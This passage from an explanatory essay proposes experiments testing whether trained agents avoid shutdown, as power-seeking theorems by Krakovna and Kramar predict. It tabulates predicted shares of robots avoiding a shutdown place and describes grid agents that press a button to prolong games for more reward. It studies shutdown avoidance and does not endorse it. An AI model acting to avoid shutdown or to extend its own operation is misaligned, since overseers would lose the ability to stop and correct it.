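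The first measurement is where the robots go in the training building. If they all learned perfectly, the robots trained on the 18 assignments that don't give the dock the highest reward would avoid it, which is 75 per cent of them. A much lower figure would mean that the procedure isn't retargetable enough, perhaps because the robots never find the workshop.

The more important test takes place in a new building, because Krakovna and Kramar's claim is about what trained agents do in situations they haven't met before. Every place where the robots could stay is unfamiliar, including one that shuts them down. The researchers vary the number of other places, n, and record the share of robots that avoid shutdown. If each place gives its reward at every step, and the robots' goals are spread evenly, that share should be n/(n + 1). The table compares this prediction with two cases in which training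 makes the robots favour shutdown.

| Other places (n) | Goals spread evenly | Fixed bias of 3 to 1 towards shutdown | Bias that grows with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 25% |

The results in the first two columns would both support the mechanism, because in both, adding places makes more robots stay on. Only those in the first column would support equal counting. If the share stayed at 25 per cent, as in the last column, extra places would be like the extra crimes in Thorstad's example.

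Thorstad gives a reason to expect something other than the first column. He argues that trained systems carry lessons over to new cases, as people do. Someone who has never seen an albino snake before won't steal an unattended one, because they have learned not to steal other things. If he is right, the robots' behaviour in the new building should depend heavily on what they learned about similar places. The researchers could check this by varying how closely the new shutdown place resembles the old dock.

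Robots like these have read no stories and follow no written instructions, so neither could explain the result. With language systems, the researchers would have to control for both. They could start every training run from the same pretrained network, then repeat the experiment with a network whose training text left out stories about machines resisting shutdown. If the resistance disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause of the original resistance.

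The same data would also be evidence about the tendency claim if the researchers gave more weight to the assignments developers are more likely to use.

Existing work covers only parts of this question. In 2022 Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a set of tools that, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), let researchers measure the incentives in the theorems in small reinforcement-learning environments, including ones with several agents. But POWER is an average of the best an agent could do in an environment, so measuring it doesn't show what training would produce there.

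A more recent study, described by Thorstad, did train agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues had agents collect coins in grid games, where an agent could make the game last longer by reaching a button. Agents that learn from ordinary rewards often press it, because they can then collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues designed a different reward, under which agents learned to collect coins well however long the game lasted, but to choose at random between a short game and a long one. So changing the reward can remove the tendency to prolong the game, at least in a small grid. A test of the theorems would have to keep the training method the same, move the rewards around the grid, sometimes putting the highest where the game ends early, and count how many agents still press the button.
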